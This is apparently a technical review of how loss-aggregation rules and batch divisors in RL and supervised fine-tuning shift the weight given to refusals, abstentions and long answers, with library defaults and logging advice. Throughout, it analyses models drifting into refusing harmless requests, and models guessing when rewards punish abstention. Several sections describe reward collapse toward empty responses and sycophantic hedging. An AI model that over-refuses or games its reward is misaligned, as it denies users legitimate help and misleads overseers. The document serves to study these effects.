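Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, tested the rules with a reward that ignores correctness altogether. A response of $T$ tokens earned

$$R = -\frac{T}{T_\text{max}}$$

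where $T_\text{max}$ is the maximum length, so the best possible response is an empty one. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and measured its accuracy on AIME 2024 every five steps.

In the main experiment, which used sequence mean, accuracy rose from 1.25% to a peak of 42.9% while the average response shrank from 4,092 to 3,073 tokens, but performance collapsed with further training. Accuracy rose at first because 98% of the untrained model's responses to the test problems hit the length limit without finishing, so shorter reasoning meant more completed answers.

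The extra weight that sequence mean gives short responses was a plausible cause of the collapse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the run with token mean and no other changes. Accuracy rose from 2.08% to 38.75% at step 165, fell to 0.42% by step 175 and reached zero at step 180.

The rule therefore did not cause the collapse. This agrees with the two-outcome calculation, in which every rule pushes towards the response with the higher reward. The difference between the two peaks is too small to interpret, since each score comes from 240 responses and has a standard error of about 3 points.

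In a run on a smaller model with a 16,000-token limit and a reward that favored brevity, the average response shrank from 11,310 to 8,015 tokens by step 65, with almost no change in accuracy. By step 125, the average length was zero. Under this reward, a 20-token refusal scores higher than any full solution, and an empty response scores higher still. If a model drifts towards bare refusals, developers should check whether the reward favors brevity before blaming the divisor.

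One control in the study shows why a rise in accuracy needs careful interpretation. The researchers shuffled the length rewards among the responses in each batch, so a response's reward was unrelated to its length. Accuracy still rose before collapsing. Shuffled rewards give each response an expected advantage of zero, so the expected first update is zero under every aggregation rule. Random drift or clipping on later updates could have produced the rise.

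### Delta-L Normalization

He and colleagues designed Delta-L Normalization to combine the low noise of sequence mean with the unbiased gradient of the constant divisor. Let $g_i$ be the gradient from response $i$, summed over its tokens and multiplied by its advantage. The method sets the coefficients $x_i$ in the combined update $\sum_i x_i g_i$.

The derivation makes two assumptions about the $g_i$. Each one has the true policy gradient as its expected value, and its variance is proportional to its length, $V T_i$. The first assumption suggests that the update will be unbiased, apart from a fixed scale factor, as long as the coefficients add up to a constant $1/M$. If the responses are independent, the variance of the update is

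$$V\sum_{i=1}^{G} x_i^2\, T_i$$

and the coefficients that minimize it are proportional to $1/T_i$. The published rule adds an exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that long responses can keep more influence:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{T_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} T_j^{-\alpha}}$$

In the experiments, $M$ is the maximum response length. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the constant divisor. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the same relative weights within a group as sequence mean. For a 20-token refusal beside a 2,000-token answer, the exponent has the following effect:

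| $\alpha$ | Weight of a refusal token relative to an answer token | Refusal's gradient share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 24% |
| 1 | 100 | 50% |

#### When length depends on the response

To show that the rule is unbiased, He and colleagues treat the lengths as fixed, as they did in their analysis of sequence mean. The proof works only if responses of every length have the same average gradient.

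Refusals do not meet this condition. In the two-outcome case, with refusal probability $p$ and reward difference $D$, each refusal contributes $(1-p)^2 D$ to the gradient on the refusal logit and each answer contributes $p^2 D$. If the model refuses 10% of the time, these contributions are $0.81D$ and $0.01D$, and the true gradient is $0.09D$. A rule that gives refusals extra weight therefore changes the expected update, even if its coefficients always add up to the same total.

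Averaging over all the groups the model might produce gives the size of the error. The table shows the results for groups of 16 with $\alpha = 1$, the same two lengths and no division by the standard deviation. An unbiased rule would give 1 in every row.

| How often the model refuses | Expected push relative to the constant divisor |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 |
| 50% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 0.13 |

The push still has the right sign, but its size depends heavily on how often the model refuses. It falls by a factor of 54 between the first row and the last, compared with about 8 under plain sequence mean. The drop is larger under Delta-L Normalization because its denominator grows with the number of short responses in the group. When 15 of 16 responses are refusals, the one answer gets about 1/94 of the weight it would have under the constant divisor.

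This matters most for a model that refuses too many harmless requests, because with $\alpha = 1$ its few answers get very little weight. If the software computed the denominator over a large mixed batch instead of one group, the factor would be close to 8, the value for sequence mean.

Math tasks also violate the condition, since wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. The violation is usually milder because their average lengths differ by a factor of perhaps two or three instead of 100.

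#### Results

He and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run. The table gives accuracy with a limit of 3,072 tokens, averaged over eight attempts per problem.

| Task and model | Sequence mean | Constant divisor | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.75$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B | 81.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 83.8% | 84.7% |
| Countdown, 7B | 82.7% | 79.0% | 82.5% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
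| Mathematics, 3B | 50.9% | 50.2% | 50.5% | 51.7% | 50.6% |
| Mathematics, 7B | 57.3% | 57.6% | 58.6% | 59.2% | 59.0% |

The researchers use $\alpha = 1$ on Countdown and $\alpha = 0.75$ on mathematics for their main results. These versions beat every standard rule in three of the four rows. Choosing the exponent separately for each task makes the method look somewhat better than it would with a single fixed exponent.

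The comparison between sequence mean and $\alpha = 1$ is the most informative because the two rules differ only in how they scale each group as a whole. Delta-L Normalization scores higher in two of these comparisons and lower in the other two. Its clearest advantage is 3.6 points, on Countdown with the 3B model. On the 7B model, accuracy falls from 82.5% to 79.7% and then rises to 82.1% as $\alpha$ increases. No theory predicts this dip, so it is probably due to chance.

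Training with the new rule was steadier. He and colleagues measured the correlation between the training step and the test score, which is 1 when accuracy rises in a straight line. With the new rule, the correlation was at least 0.94 in all six settings, compared with 0.65 to 0.98 for sequence mean and 0.13 to 0.94 for the constant divisor.

### Learning the length preference

The other new rule, λ-GRPO, lets training choose how much length should matter. Wang, Zhao and colleagues begin with token mean and multiply the weight of each response's tokens by a factor $f_i$, so the per-token weight within a group becomes $f_i/\sum_j T_j$. The factor comes from three steps:

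$$h_i = 1 + r\,\frac{T_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad g_i = h_i^{\lambda}, \qquad f_i = G\,\frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} e^{g_j}}$$

The first step measures how far a response's length is from the group average $\mu$, in standard deviations $\sigma$, and scales the result by $r = 1/9$. The second raises it to the power $\lambda$. (Here $g_i$ is a number, not a gradient.) The third rescales the factors so that they add up to $G$. A positive $\lambda$ gives more weight to long responses, and a negative one gives more to short responses. Training starts at $\lambda = 0$, which is exactly token mean, and adjusts $\lambda$ by gradient descent on the same loss as the model.

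Moderate values of $\lambda$ change the weights very little. In a group of eight 20-token refusals and eight 2,000-token answers, $\lambda = -1$ gives a refusal token 1.25 times the weight of an answer token. $\lambda$ would have to fall to about −13 to match the 100-fold ratio of sequence mean.

The learning rule for $\lambda$ is also questionable. Updating $\lambda$ to lower the loss moves weight towards responses with positive advantages, which improves the loss without improving the model. The first update lowers $\lambda$ by about 0.011 if the eight refusals in that group are right and raises it by the same amount if they are wrong. Even 160 such updates in the same direction would give refusal tokens only about 1.5 times the weight of answer tokens. The method uses one $\lambda$ for all prompts, so these increases and decreases would largely cancel in a balanced mix of harmful and harmless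 requests.

The measured gains are larger than expected from these small changes in weight. Average accuracy was 37.8% for the 1.5B model, 43.8% for the 3B model and 53.5% for the 7B model. These scores are 1.2 to 1.6 points above token mean and 1.0 to 1.9 points above sequence mean. Sequence mean and token mean, which differ much more in how they weight responses, were at most 0.6 points apart in the same experiments. Either small adjustments in the right direction help more than large ones, or some of the improvement is due to chance. The results table has only one score per method and model size, which is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

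### Why the results disagree

The effect of the aggregation rule depends first on how much response lengths vary. If all responses had the same length, every rule would give the same relative weights. In the λ-GRPO experiments, responses from the 3B model settled at around 660 to 700 tokens on average, under a limit of 2,048, and the standard rules produced almost the same final results. Results differed more on Countdown, where many responses reached the length limit. Lengths vary much more in a batch that mixes 20-token refusals with 2,000-token answers than in typical mathematics training, so the small differences measured on mathematics may not hold for such a batch.

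The starting model also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of length, because base and instruction-tuned models begin with different response lengths, accuracy and amounts left to learn. Liu, Liu and colleagues changed all of these at once when they switched models.

Clipping may also have cancelled part of sequence mean's emphasis on short responses, because both studies used off-policy updates, in which the model learns from responses written by an earlier version of itself. He et al. took four updates from each batch, and Lin et al. took eight.

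Khatri and colleagues allowed the model to run up to eight updates ahead of the version generating responses. Their final recipe uses a loss called CISPO, which caps the probability ratio and treats it as a fixed coefficient, so every token keeps its gradient. Prompt mean had the highest ceiling in their first comparison, which used ordinary clipping, but its ceiling was barely higher than sequence mean's in the second, which used CISPO. The change in clipping could explain this, but the second recipe differed in several other ways, and no published experiment seems to vary the aggregation rule and the clipping method together.

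The choice of checkpoint can also reverse a ranking. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, token mean mostly had higher peak accuracy than sequence mean but lower accuracy at the last step. Reporting the best checkpoint therefore tends to favour a rule whose accuracy peaks high and then declines.

### No counts of refusals or abstentions

None of these experiments reports how often the model refused, abstained or declined a harmless request. No published ablation of the aggregation rule appears to measure any of these rates.

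The rewards would also have limited what such a count could show. An abstention earns 0 in He and colleagues' experiments and −1 in Khatri and colleagues', the same as a wrong answer in both cases. Wang, Zhao and colleagues give −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a wrong answer without it, so a model that just wrote that it did not know would score worse than one that guessed. Only the brevity reward favours short refusals, and it does so whether or not the question has an answer.

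Researchers who still have the outputs of these runs could count abstentions to measure how quickly each rule removes them when the reward penalizes abstaining or treats it as a failure. To learn how the rules affect abstentions that deserve a reward, they would need new runs with questions the model cannot answer and a reward for saying so.

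## Which responses share a divisor: prompts, micro-batches and mixed tasks

Developers of general-purpose models often train on several kinds of task at once, so a batch can contain both requests that the model should refuse and mathematics problems that take thousands of tokens to solve. When responses share a divisor, each one's length affects the weight of the others. The aggregation rule and the way the software splits the batch determine which responses share a divisor.

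### Refusals in the same batch as mathematics

Suppose a batch contains 64 prompts with 16 responses each. Half of the prompts are harmful requests, and each gets eight refusals of 20 tokens and eight compliant answers of 480 tokens, for a total of 4,000 tokens per prompt. The other half are mathematics problems, and each gets 16 solutions of 8,000 tokens, for a total of 128,000 tokens per prompt.

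| Rule | Gradient share of the safety prompts | Gradient share of the refusals | Refusal token relative to a compliant token | Refusal token relative to a mathematics token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean | 50% | 25% | 24 | 400 |
| Token mean | 3% | 0.12% | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt mean | 50% | 2% | 1 | 32 |

The constant divisor gives the same figures as token mean.

Giving refusal tokens a different weight from compliant tokens can distort the choice between refusing and complying. The weight of a refusal token relative to a mathematics token determines how much of the update goes to safety and how much to mathematics. Prompt mean gives refusal tokens the same weight as compliant tokens but 32 times the weight of mathematics tokens, which has roughly the same effect as multiplying the reward on every safety prompt by 32. A developer may want that emphasis, but it results from response lengths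 rather than a decision about how much safety matters.

Under prompt mean, a token's weight also depends on how often the model refuses. If refusals are 20 tokens long and answers are 480, a group with 15 refusals and one answer has 780 tokens, and a group with one refusal and 15 answers has 7,220. Each token therefore weighs about nine times as much in the first group. As a result, a model that wrongly refuses nearly every harmless request gets a stronger correction than one that wrongly answers nearly every harmful request, the reverse of what happens under sequence mean.

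The refusals' small share under token mean matters mainly because of gradient noise. He and colleagues found that the variance of a response's gradient grows in proportion to the response's length. If that holds here and advantages are of similar size, the mathematics solutions contribute 97% of the noise in this batch.

Token mean also makes the weight of a refusal depend on the mix of tasks in each batch. If all 64 prompts were safety prompts, each refusal token would weigh 16.5 times as much as it does in the mixed batch. With a constant divisor, its weight would be the same in both.

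The training mix can change unintentionally because many large systems generate responses and update the model at the same time, and short responses finish first. *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent trained on mobile and desktop tasks, and reports that the two domains differ tenfold in how long an attempt takes and in how often a group carries any learning signal. These differences shift the mix away from the intended one. The developers gave each domain a quota in every batch and paused the faster domain when it got too far ahead. They also used a fixed length cap as the divisor, so a batch with unusually short responses did not get larger token weights.

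### Evidence from mixed training runs

In *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), the Chinese company Meituan reports that training its 560-billion-parameter model on several domains at once often caused negative transfer, in which learning one domain harms another. Meituan attributes this to shifts between successive batches, caused by differences in responses across domains, and plots the length distributions as evidence. It trained separate models for science and mathematics, code, and agentic tasks, merged them, and finished with a general round of reinforcement learning.

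Meituan did not test whether a different aggregation rule would have helped. Its published loss divided by a constant, the maximum generation length. If the mixed runs used the same loss, a divisor that changed from batch to batch cannot have caused the negative transfer.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA also separated domains in *Nemotron-Cascade*, training on human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering one after another. They give the large variation in response length as one reason, mainly because it slows training and makes settings such as the length limit harder to choose. In the preference stage, however, half the prompts in every batch called for an instant answer and half for an answer after long reasoning. An equal split gives the two modes equal total weight under sequence mean or prompt mean, but under token mean the reasoning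 mode would get most of the weight.

Other results suggest that mixing domains need not do harm. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 examples from each of six domains (mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and questions about tables), separately and then together. In the single-domain runs, responses became longer in mathematics and science and shorter in code, logic and table questions. Answers about tables stayed short in the mixed run too. Even so, the mixed run matched or beat the single-domain runs on most tests. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the team chose mixed training because training on one domain after another eroded earlier gains.

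Interference can also occur when domains never share a batch, so a shared divisor can't be its only cause. In *CARE-RL* (2026), Qwen3-4B trained on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics, and its instruction-following score fell from 38.6 after the first stage to 36.7 after the last. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that interference between mathematics and chat persisted at ratios from 1:9 to 9:1, so changing the mix does not fully remove it.

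In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring how tasks compete within a batch. They trained three small models with GRPO, drew tasks with equal probability, and recorded the squared size of each task's gradient. In one mixture, the squared gradient size was up to 15 times as large for code as for competition mathematics. In another, it was up to 33 times as large for basic arithmetic as for harder problems, although the model had little left to learn about arithmetic after early training.

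Wu and colleagues found no clear link between gradient size and response length, and they expected none because the loss averages over tokens. But gradient size can still depend on length after averaging. If the gradients of different tokens are nearly perpendicular, the squared size of their average shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of tokens, so short responses should produce larger gradients under sequence mean. The lack of a clear link suggests that other differences between tasks can outweigh length.

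These studies show that domains differ in response length and can interfere with each other. None compares aggregation rules on a mixed batch and then counts refusals. Khatri and colleagues found that prompt-mean aggregation gave the highest fitted ceiling, but on mathematics alone.

### Local and global divisors

Gradient accumulation processes a large batch in pieces, called micro-batches, and adds up their gradients. Training on several devices splits the batch again. Each device computes the gradient for its part, and the software averages these gradients.

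Under token mean, the divisor should be the number of tokens in the whole batch. Code that sees only one micro-batch at a time may divide by the tokens in that micro-batch and then average over the $M$ micro-batches. The per-token weight becomes

$$w_i = \frac{1}{M\sum_{j \in m} T_j}$$

where $m$ is the micro-batch that contains response $i$. This has the same form as prompt mean, except that the responses sharing a divisor are the ones that happened to land in the same piece.

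Suppose ten 20-token refusals fill one micro-batch and ten 2,000-token answers fill another. If the loss is averaged within each micro-batch and then across the two, each refusal token has a weight of 1/400 and each answer token has a weight of 1/40,000, a ratio of 100. These are the same weights that sequence mean would give, although the loss may be set to "token mean" in the configuration file. Dividing by the total token count across both micro-batches gives every token the same weight, 1/20,200.

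The size of the error depends on how the software assigns responses to micro-batches. If it assigns these 20 responses at random to two micro-batches of ten, a refusal token has on average 1.1 times the weight of an answer token. With micro-batches of two the ratio is 32, and with micro-batches of one it is 100. Reducing the micro-batch size to save memory can therefore change what the model learns.

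NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* illustrates the error with a batch of 16 tokens split into micro-batches of ten and six. Averaging within each micro-batch and then across the two gives each token in the first a weight of 1/20 and each token in the second a weight of 1/12, instead of 1/16. NeMo RL avoids this by first counting the tokens in the full batch and passing the total to the loss function. For a loss that averages over responses, it passes the number of responses instead.

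Two common ways to reduce padding also affect which responses share a divisor:

- **Sorting by length** puts responses of similar length in the same micro-batch. This produces the ten-and-ten arrangement above, where local averaging does the most damage.
- **Packing** joins several short responses end to end in one row. If the code then averages over rows instead of responses, sequence mean turns into a local token mean. A row of 100 refusals has as many tokens as a row with one 2,000-token answer, so all their tokens get the same weight.

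A third approach is to fill each micro-batch up to a token limit. The verl library offers this as an option, with a default limit of 16,384 tokens per processor. Ignoring the prompts, a micro-batch of that size holds 819 refusals or eight long answers. Because both kinds of micro-batch have nearly the same number of tokens, a local token mean would distort the weights little. A local average over responses would distort them a great deal, since each refusal would get 1/819 of its micro-batch's weight and each answer 1/8. Sequence mean therefore also needs a global count, but of responses instead of tokens.

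Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter medical model on multiple-choice questions with a local divisor, taking the token mean over the local batch. They note that results vary slightly with the local batch size. The variation may well be slight when the questions are all of one type, but the examples above show that it can be much larger when refusals and long answers share a batch.

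### The gradient-accumulation error of 2024

For years, the same mistake affected supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses and each token's loss is its negative log-probability. Training libraries averaged this loss within each micro-batch and then over micro-batches, so a token in a micro-batch of short examples counted for more than a token in a micro-batch of long examples.

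In *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), Daniel and Michael Han, who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, trained with an effective batch of 16 examples, split into micro-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. All five runs should have had the same loss curve, but the loss was higher in runs with more accumulation steps. The Hans credit a researcher named Zhaofeng with finding the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024.

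When the Hans removed the denominator from the loss, the curves matched, which pointed to the denominator as the cause. Accumulating gradients at higher precision made no difference, which counted against the popular explanation that rounding error in the running sum was to blame. The Hans also measured the distance between the trained weights and those of a run without accumulation. It rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of steps increased, while rounding alone accounted for about 0.0068.

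The Hans also offer a proof that the faulty method always gives a higher loss. The proof assumes that every example has the same total loss, so short examples have a higher loss per token. If short examples had a lower loss per token, as formulaic refusals may, the faulty method could give a lower loss.

Unsloth's correction counts the tokens before computing any gradients. By 17 October 2024, the Hans had worked with Hugging Face to correct its trainers. According to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, the trainer now gives the loss function `num_items_in_batch`, the number of tokens to predict across all the accumulated micro-batches. If a custom loss omits this value, the trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps instead, so averaging within each micro-batch would bring the old error back.

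### Supervised fine-tuning on refusals

Unequal weights can do more lasting harm in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning with a group baseline. With a group baseline and two possible responses, the model moves towards the response with the higher reward whatever the weights. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward or baseline, so the model copies the frequencies in its training data, and unequal weights change the frequencies it learns.

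Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the examples for some type of prompt are refusals, and the model can't tell which prompts should get one. If a refusal token has weight $w_r$ and an answer token has weight $w_a$, the loss on the opening token is lowest when the model refuses with probability

$$p^* = \frac{q\,w_r}{q\,w_r + (1-q)\,w_a}$$

With equal weights, the model's refusal rate matches the share of refusals in the data. The following table gives the calculated results of local averaging when 10% of the examples are 20-token refusals and the rest are 2,000-token answers, in a large dataset with random micro-batches.

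| Examples per micro-batch | Weight of a refusal token relative to an answer token | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 92% |
| 2 | 11 | 54% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Any, with a global count | 1 | 10% |

Reducing the micro-batch from four examples to one to save memory could turn a model that rarely refuses these prompts into one that nearly always does. Deliberately averaging the loss within each example has the same effect.

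The result depends on the model being unable to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If it can, and harmful prompts always come with refusals and harmless ones with answers, the best refusal rate is 100% for harmful prompts and 0% for harmless ones, whatever the weights. The weights then affect only how quickly the model reaches those rates. The distortion should be strongest on borderline requests, where annotators disagree and similar prompts have different example responses. The Hans did not count refusals, so we don't know how large the effect was in models trained before the correction.

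### Defaults in four libraries

The main open-source libraries now mostly default to token mean, but they differ in which tokens the divisor counts.

| Library | Default rule | Tokens in the divisor |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, June 2026 | `dapo` (token mean) | All tokens in the accumulated batch |
| verl, July 2026 | `token-mean` | All tokens in the batch, if the trainer supplies the count |
| Swift (ms-swift), version 4.1 | None stated with the loss formulas | All processes for `dapo`, the local batch for `bnpo` |
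| TorchRL, version 0.11 | `token_mean` | The tokens passed to the loss function in one call |

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* warns TRL users against the `grpo` option, which is sequence mean, because of its length bias. It also documents `bnpo`, a token mean over the local batch, and notes that this matches `grpo` when each device handles one response at a time. TRL limits responses to 256 generated tokens by default, so under sequence mean a token in a 20-token refusal can weigh at most 12.8 times as much as a token in the longest response. A quick trial with default settings would therefore understate the effect of changing the rule in a run with long reasoning.

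verl's guide to GRPO says that the micro-batch size should not change how training behaves. The library's aggregation function takes the global number of tokens as an input, so that splitting the work across processors does not change the loss. If the input is missing, the function stops with an error when several workers share the batch. With a single worker, it silently counts the tokens in the micro-batch instead. A developer who calls the function from custom code on one device can therefore get a local divisor without any warning. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language list of settings, confirms that `token-mean` is the default.

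Swift's formula for `dapo` sums tokens across processes but does not show whether it also sums them across accumulation steps, so a developer who uses accumulation would need to check that.

The `prompt_mean` option in TorchRL, a library from the PyTorch project, has a misleading name. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.grpo* defines it as an average over the tokens of each response, followed by an average over responses, which is sequence mean. The default, `token_mean`, averages over only the tokens in the current call, so a training loop that accumulates gradients over several calls divides each call's loss by that call's token count. The `none` option returns the separate token losses, so a developer can divide by a global token count instead.

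### Logging weights by type of behaviour

Standard training logs don't measure how much weight refusals get. TRL records the average, minimum and maximum response length, the average reward, and the fraction of samples in groups where every response got the same reward, but it doesn't break any of these down by behaviour.

To get that breakdown, a developer first needs a label for each response, such as refusal, abstention, clarifying question or full answer. Matching opening phrases is cheap but misses refusals that follow a long stretch of reasoning, so a classifier that reads the final answer is safer. For each type of behaviour $c$, the log can then include the average per-token weight and the gradient share:

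$$S_c = \frac{\sum_{i \in c} w_i T_i}{\sum_{i} w_i T_i}$$

Measuring $w_i$ is better than computing it from the formula the code is supposed to follow. The final loss is a weighted sum of token losses, so its derivative with respect to one token's loss is $w_i$. In PyTorch, the developer can call `retain_grad()` on the array of token losses before aggregation and read the array's gradient after the backward pass. This gradient includes any division by accumulation steps. The developer has to remove any factor that the library adds to offset averaging across devices or to avoid rounding errors.

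The batch of ten refusals and ten long answers makes a good test case. A developer can run it once as a single batch, once with the refusals and answers in separate micro-batches, and once with five of each in both micro-batches. Under a correct token mean, every token has a weight of 1/20,200 in all three runs. A local divisor changes the weights only in the second run, to 1/400 for refusal tokens and 1/40,000 for answer tokens, so a test that uses only a random mixture could miss the error.

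Responses with zero advantage add nothing to the policy gradient, but under token mean their tokens still enlarge the divisor. If half of the mathematics groups in the first example contained only correct solutions, those groups would make up 48% of the batch's weight without contributing to the update. Logging $S_c$ a second time, without the zero-advantage responses, gives a better idea of how much the refusals count relative to the other responses that affect the update. Splitting $S_c$ by the sign of the advantage also shows whether refusals mostly score above or below their group's average reward.

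Responses with equal weights can still have very unequal gradients, as Wu and colleagues found across tasks. Measuring the squared gradient for each type of behaviour takes a separate backward pass, so a developer might do it only every few hundred steps. But gradient size is a poor guide to learning. When Wu and colleagues sampled large-gradient tasks more often, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on four varied tasks fell from 62.0% to 60.5%. The log should therefore also track the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful prompts and a fixed set of harmless ones, at the same steps as the weights.

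## Refusals and admissions of uncertainty in reinforcement-learning experiments

Reinforcement learning can train a model to almost never say "I don't know", or to say little else. Four recent studies report one or both outcomes. None of them varies the loss aggregation rule, so judging its role requires looking at what the researchers did change and working out what the rewards alone would do under any rule.

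### When guessing costs nothing

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Even a guess with a 2% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", so training favours guessing under any aggregation rule.

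Abstention on unanswerable questions fell in all four models, by more than 80% in the worst cases according to the paper. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards, a fall of 73%.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made these from ordinary problems, for example by deleting a condition that the solution needs. On an unanswerable problem, the reward was 1 for abstaining and 0 for any other response. The table gives abstention rates on three sets of unanswerable questions after ordinary training and after training that included the unanswerable problems.

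| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The small mathematics model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. Its average abstention rate reached about 90% when these problems made up 30% of the data. It may have abstained too rarely to learn from a smaller share. Each batch had 1,024 prompts with one response per prompt, so a 10% share would include about 102 unanswerable problems. If the model abstained on 1% of them, the batch would contain about one abstention to reinforce.

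The high rates on factual questions are less impressive than they look, because that test contains only unanswerable questions and a model that always abstained would score 100%. The study's answerable benchmarks are all mathematics, where accuracy fell by 0 to 5 points on grade-school problems and by 3 to 10 on AMC 2023. The 10-point fall was in the 1.5B model, which had barely learned to abstain on mathematics, so unnecessary abstentions probably don't explain all of the lost accuracy.

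The paper's list of settings does not include an aggregation rule. Shi and colleagues probably used token mean, the default in the verl library they trained with. The runs with different shares of unanswerable problems had identical settings, so the data, not the aggregation rule, raised abstention from 1% to 81%.

The baseline is also an unlikely cause if the rule was token mean, since errors in PPO's predicted rewards then cancel on average.

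### What an abstention is worth

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages. A second language model judged the answers. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong one earned −1, and an abstention earned $a$, which varied between runs.

If the model is right with probability $q$, answering earns $2q-1$ on average, so answering is better than abstaining when $q$ exceeds $(1+a)/2$. The table below compares this threshold with the trained models' behaviour on CRAG. The rates of correct answers and abstentions follow from the paper's scores.

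| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The abstention rate rises steadily with the reward for abstaining. When that reward is −1, which the paper calls the binary scheme, an abstention can never get a positive advantage. If a group contains no correct answer, all its rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. If it does contain a correct answer, the abstentions get the same negative advantage as the wrong answers.

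In the ternary scheme, which gives abstentions a reward of 0, an abstention gets a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones in its group. For example, in a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.625, so the abstention is well above average. Wei and colleagues describe any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer as discouraging abstention, which does not hold for every such group. They did find that abstention declined over training across these groups as a whole, probably because correct answers were common in many of them.

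The ternary scheme seems to teach the model to abstain when it should. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model abstained 84.5% of the time and answered wrongly 15.5%. Models trained only for accuracy gave wrong answers to nearly all of these questions.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention on questions the model could not answer. Before training, they sampled 256 responses to each training question, and if none was right, they labeled the question so that abstaining on it earned +1. Adding this rule to the binary scheme raised abstention from 0.2% to 11.4%. Adding it to the ternary scheme lowered accuracy by 2 points and barely changed abstention. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

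It is unclear which aggregation rule these runs used. The paper gives the sequence-mean formula, but the training used the verl library, and according to verl's guide to GRPO, all of its example scripts for the method keep the token-mean default.

The three-outcome calculation used the same rewards as the ternary scheme, and under sequence mean, most of the probability lost by wrong answers went to 20-token abstentions. Sequence mean could also have raised the 24% figure here, but the length gap between abstentions and answers was probably much smaller, because the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before any final answer, including "I don't know", and responses were limited to 2,048 tokens. The change in reward can explain the differences between the rows without any effect of length, since the rest of the recipe apparently stayed the same.

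#### A marking error that produced near-total abstention

In another run with the ternary scheme, Wei and colleagues used a simple rule-based checker instead of a language model to judge answers. The trained model answered 3.6% of the questions incorrectly and almost none correctly, and it abstained on about 96%.

A rule-based checker tends to reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, but the checker accepts only two-thirds of its correct answers. The model's apparent accuracy is then 40%, so the average reward is −0.2 for answering and 0 for abstaining, and training pushes the model towards abstention under every aggregation rule. If a model starts to abstain on everything, its developer should read a sample of the answers marked wrong before changing the loss.

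### Short hedges in sycophancy training

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained models to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the evidence. They used GRPO with four responses per prompt. Most of the reward came from comparing each response with a reference response written without pressure from the user. A classifier estimated whether the two texts agreed, contradicted each other or did neither.

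In the first version of the training, the average response shrank to fewer than 60 tokens by step 400, and many were single hedging sentences. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the starting model's, rose to 0.74. In the final version, the divergence was 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B, and responses averaged about 271 tokens.

The paper attributes the collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Short hedges all earn similar rewards, so the standard deviation approaches zero, the advantages vanish and learning stops.

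The vanished-gradient explanation works only if the rewards are exactly equal, or so close that the small constant usually added to the divisor matters. Otherwise, dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges small differences. Rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The model would then learn strongly from trivial differences between hedges, which fits the rising KL divergence better than a vanished gradient does. Equal rewards could explain why a model keeps giving short hedges, but not why it started giving them.

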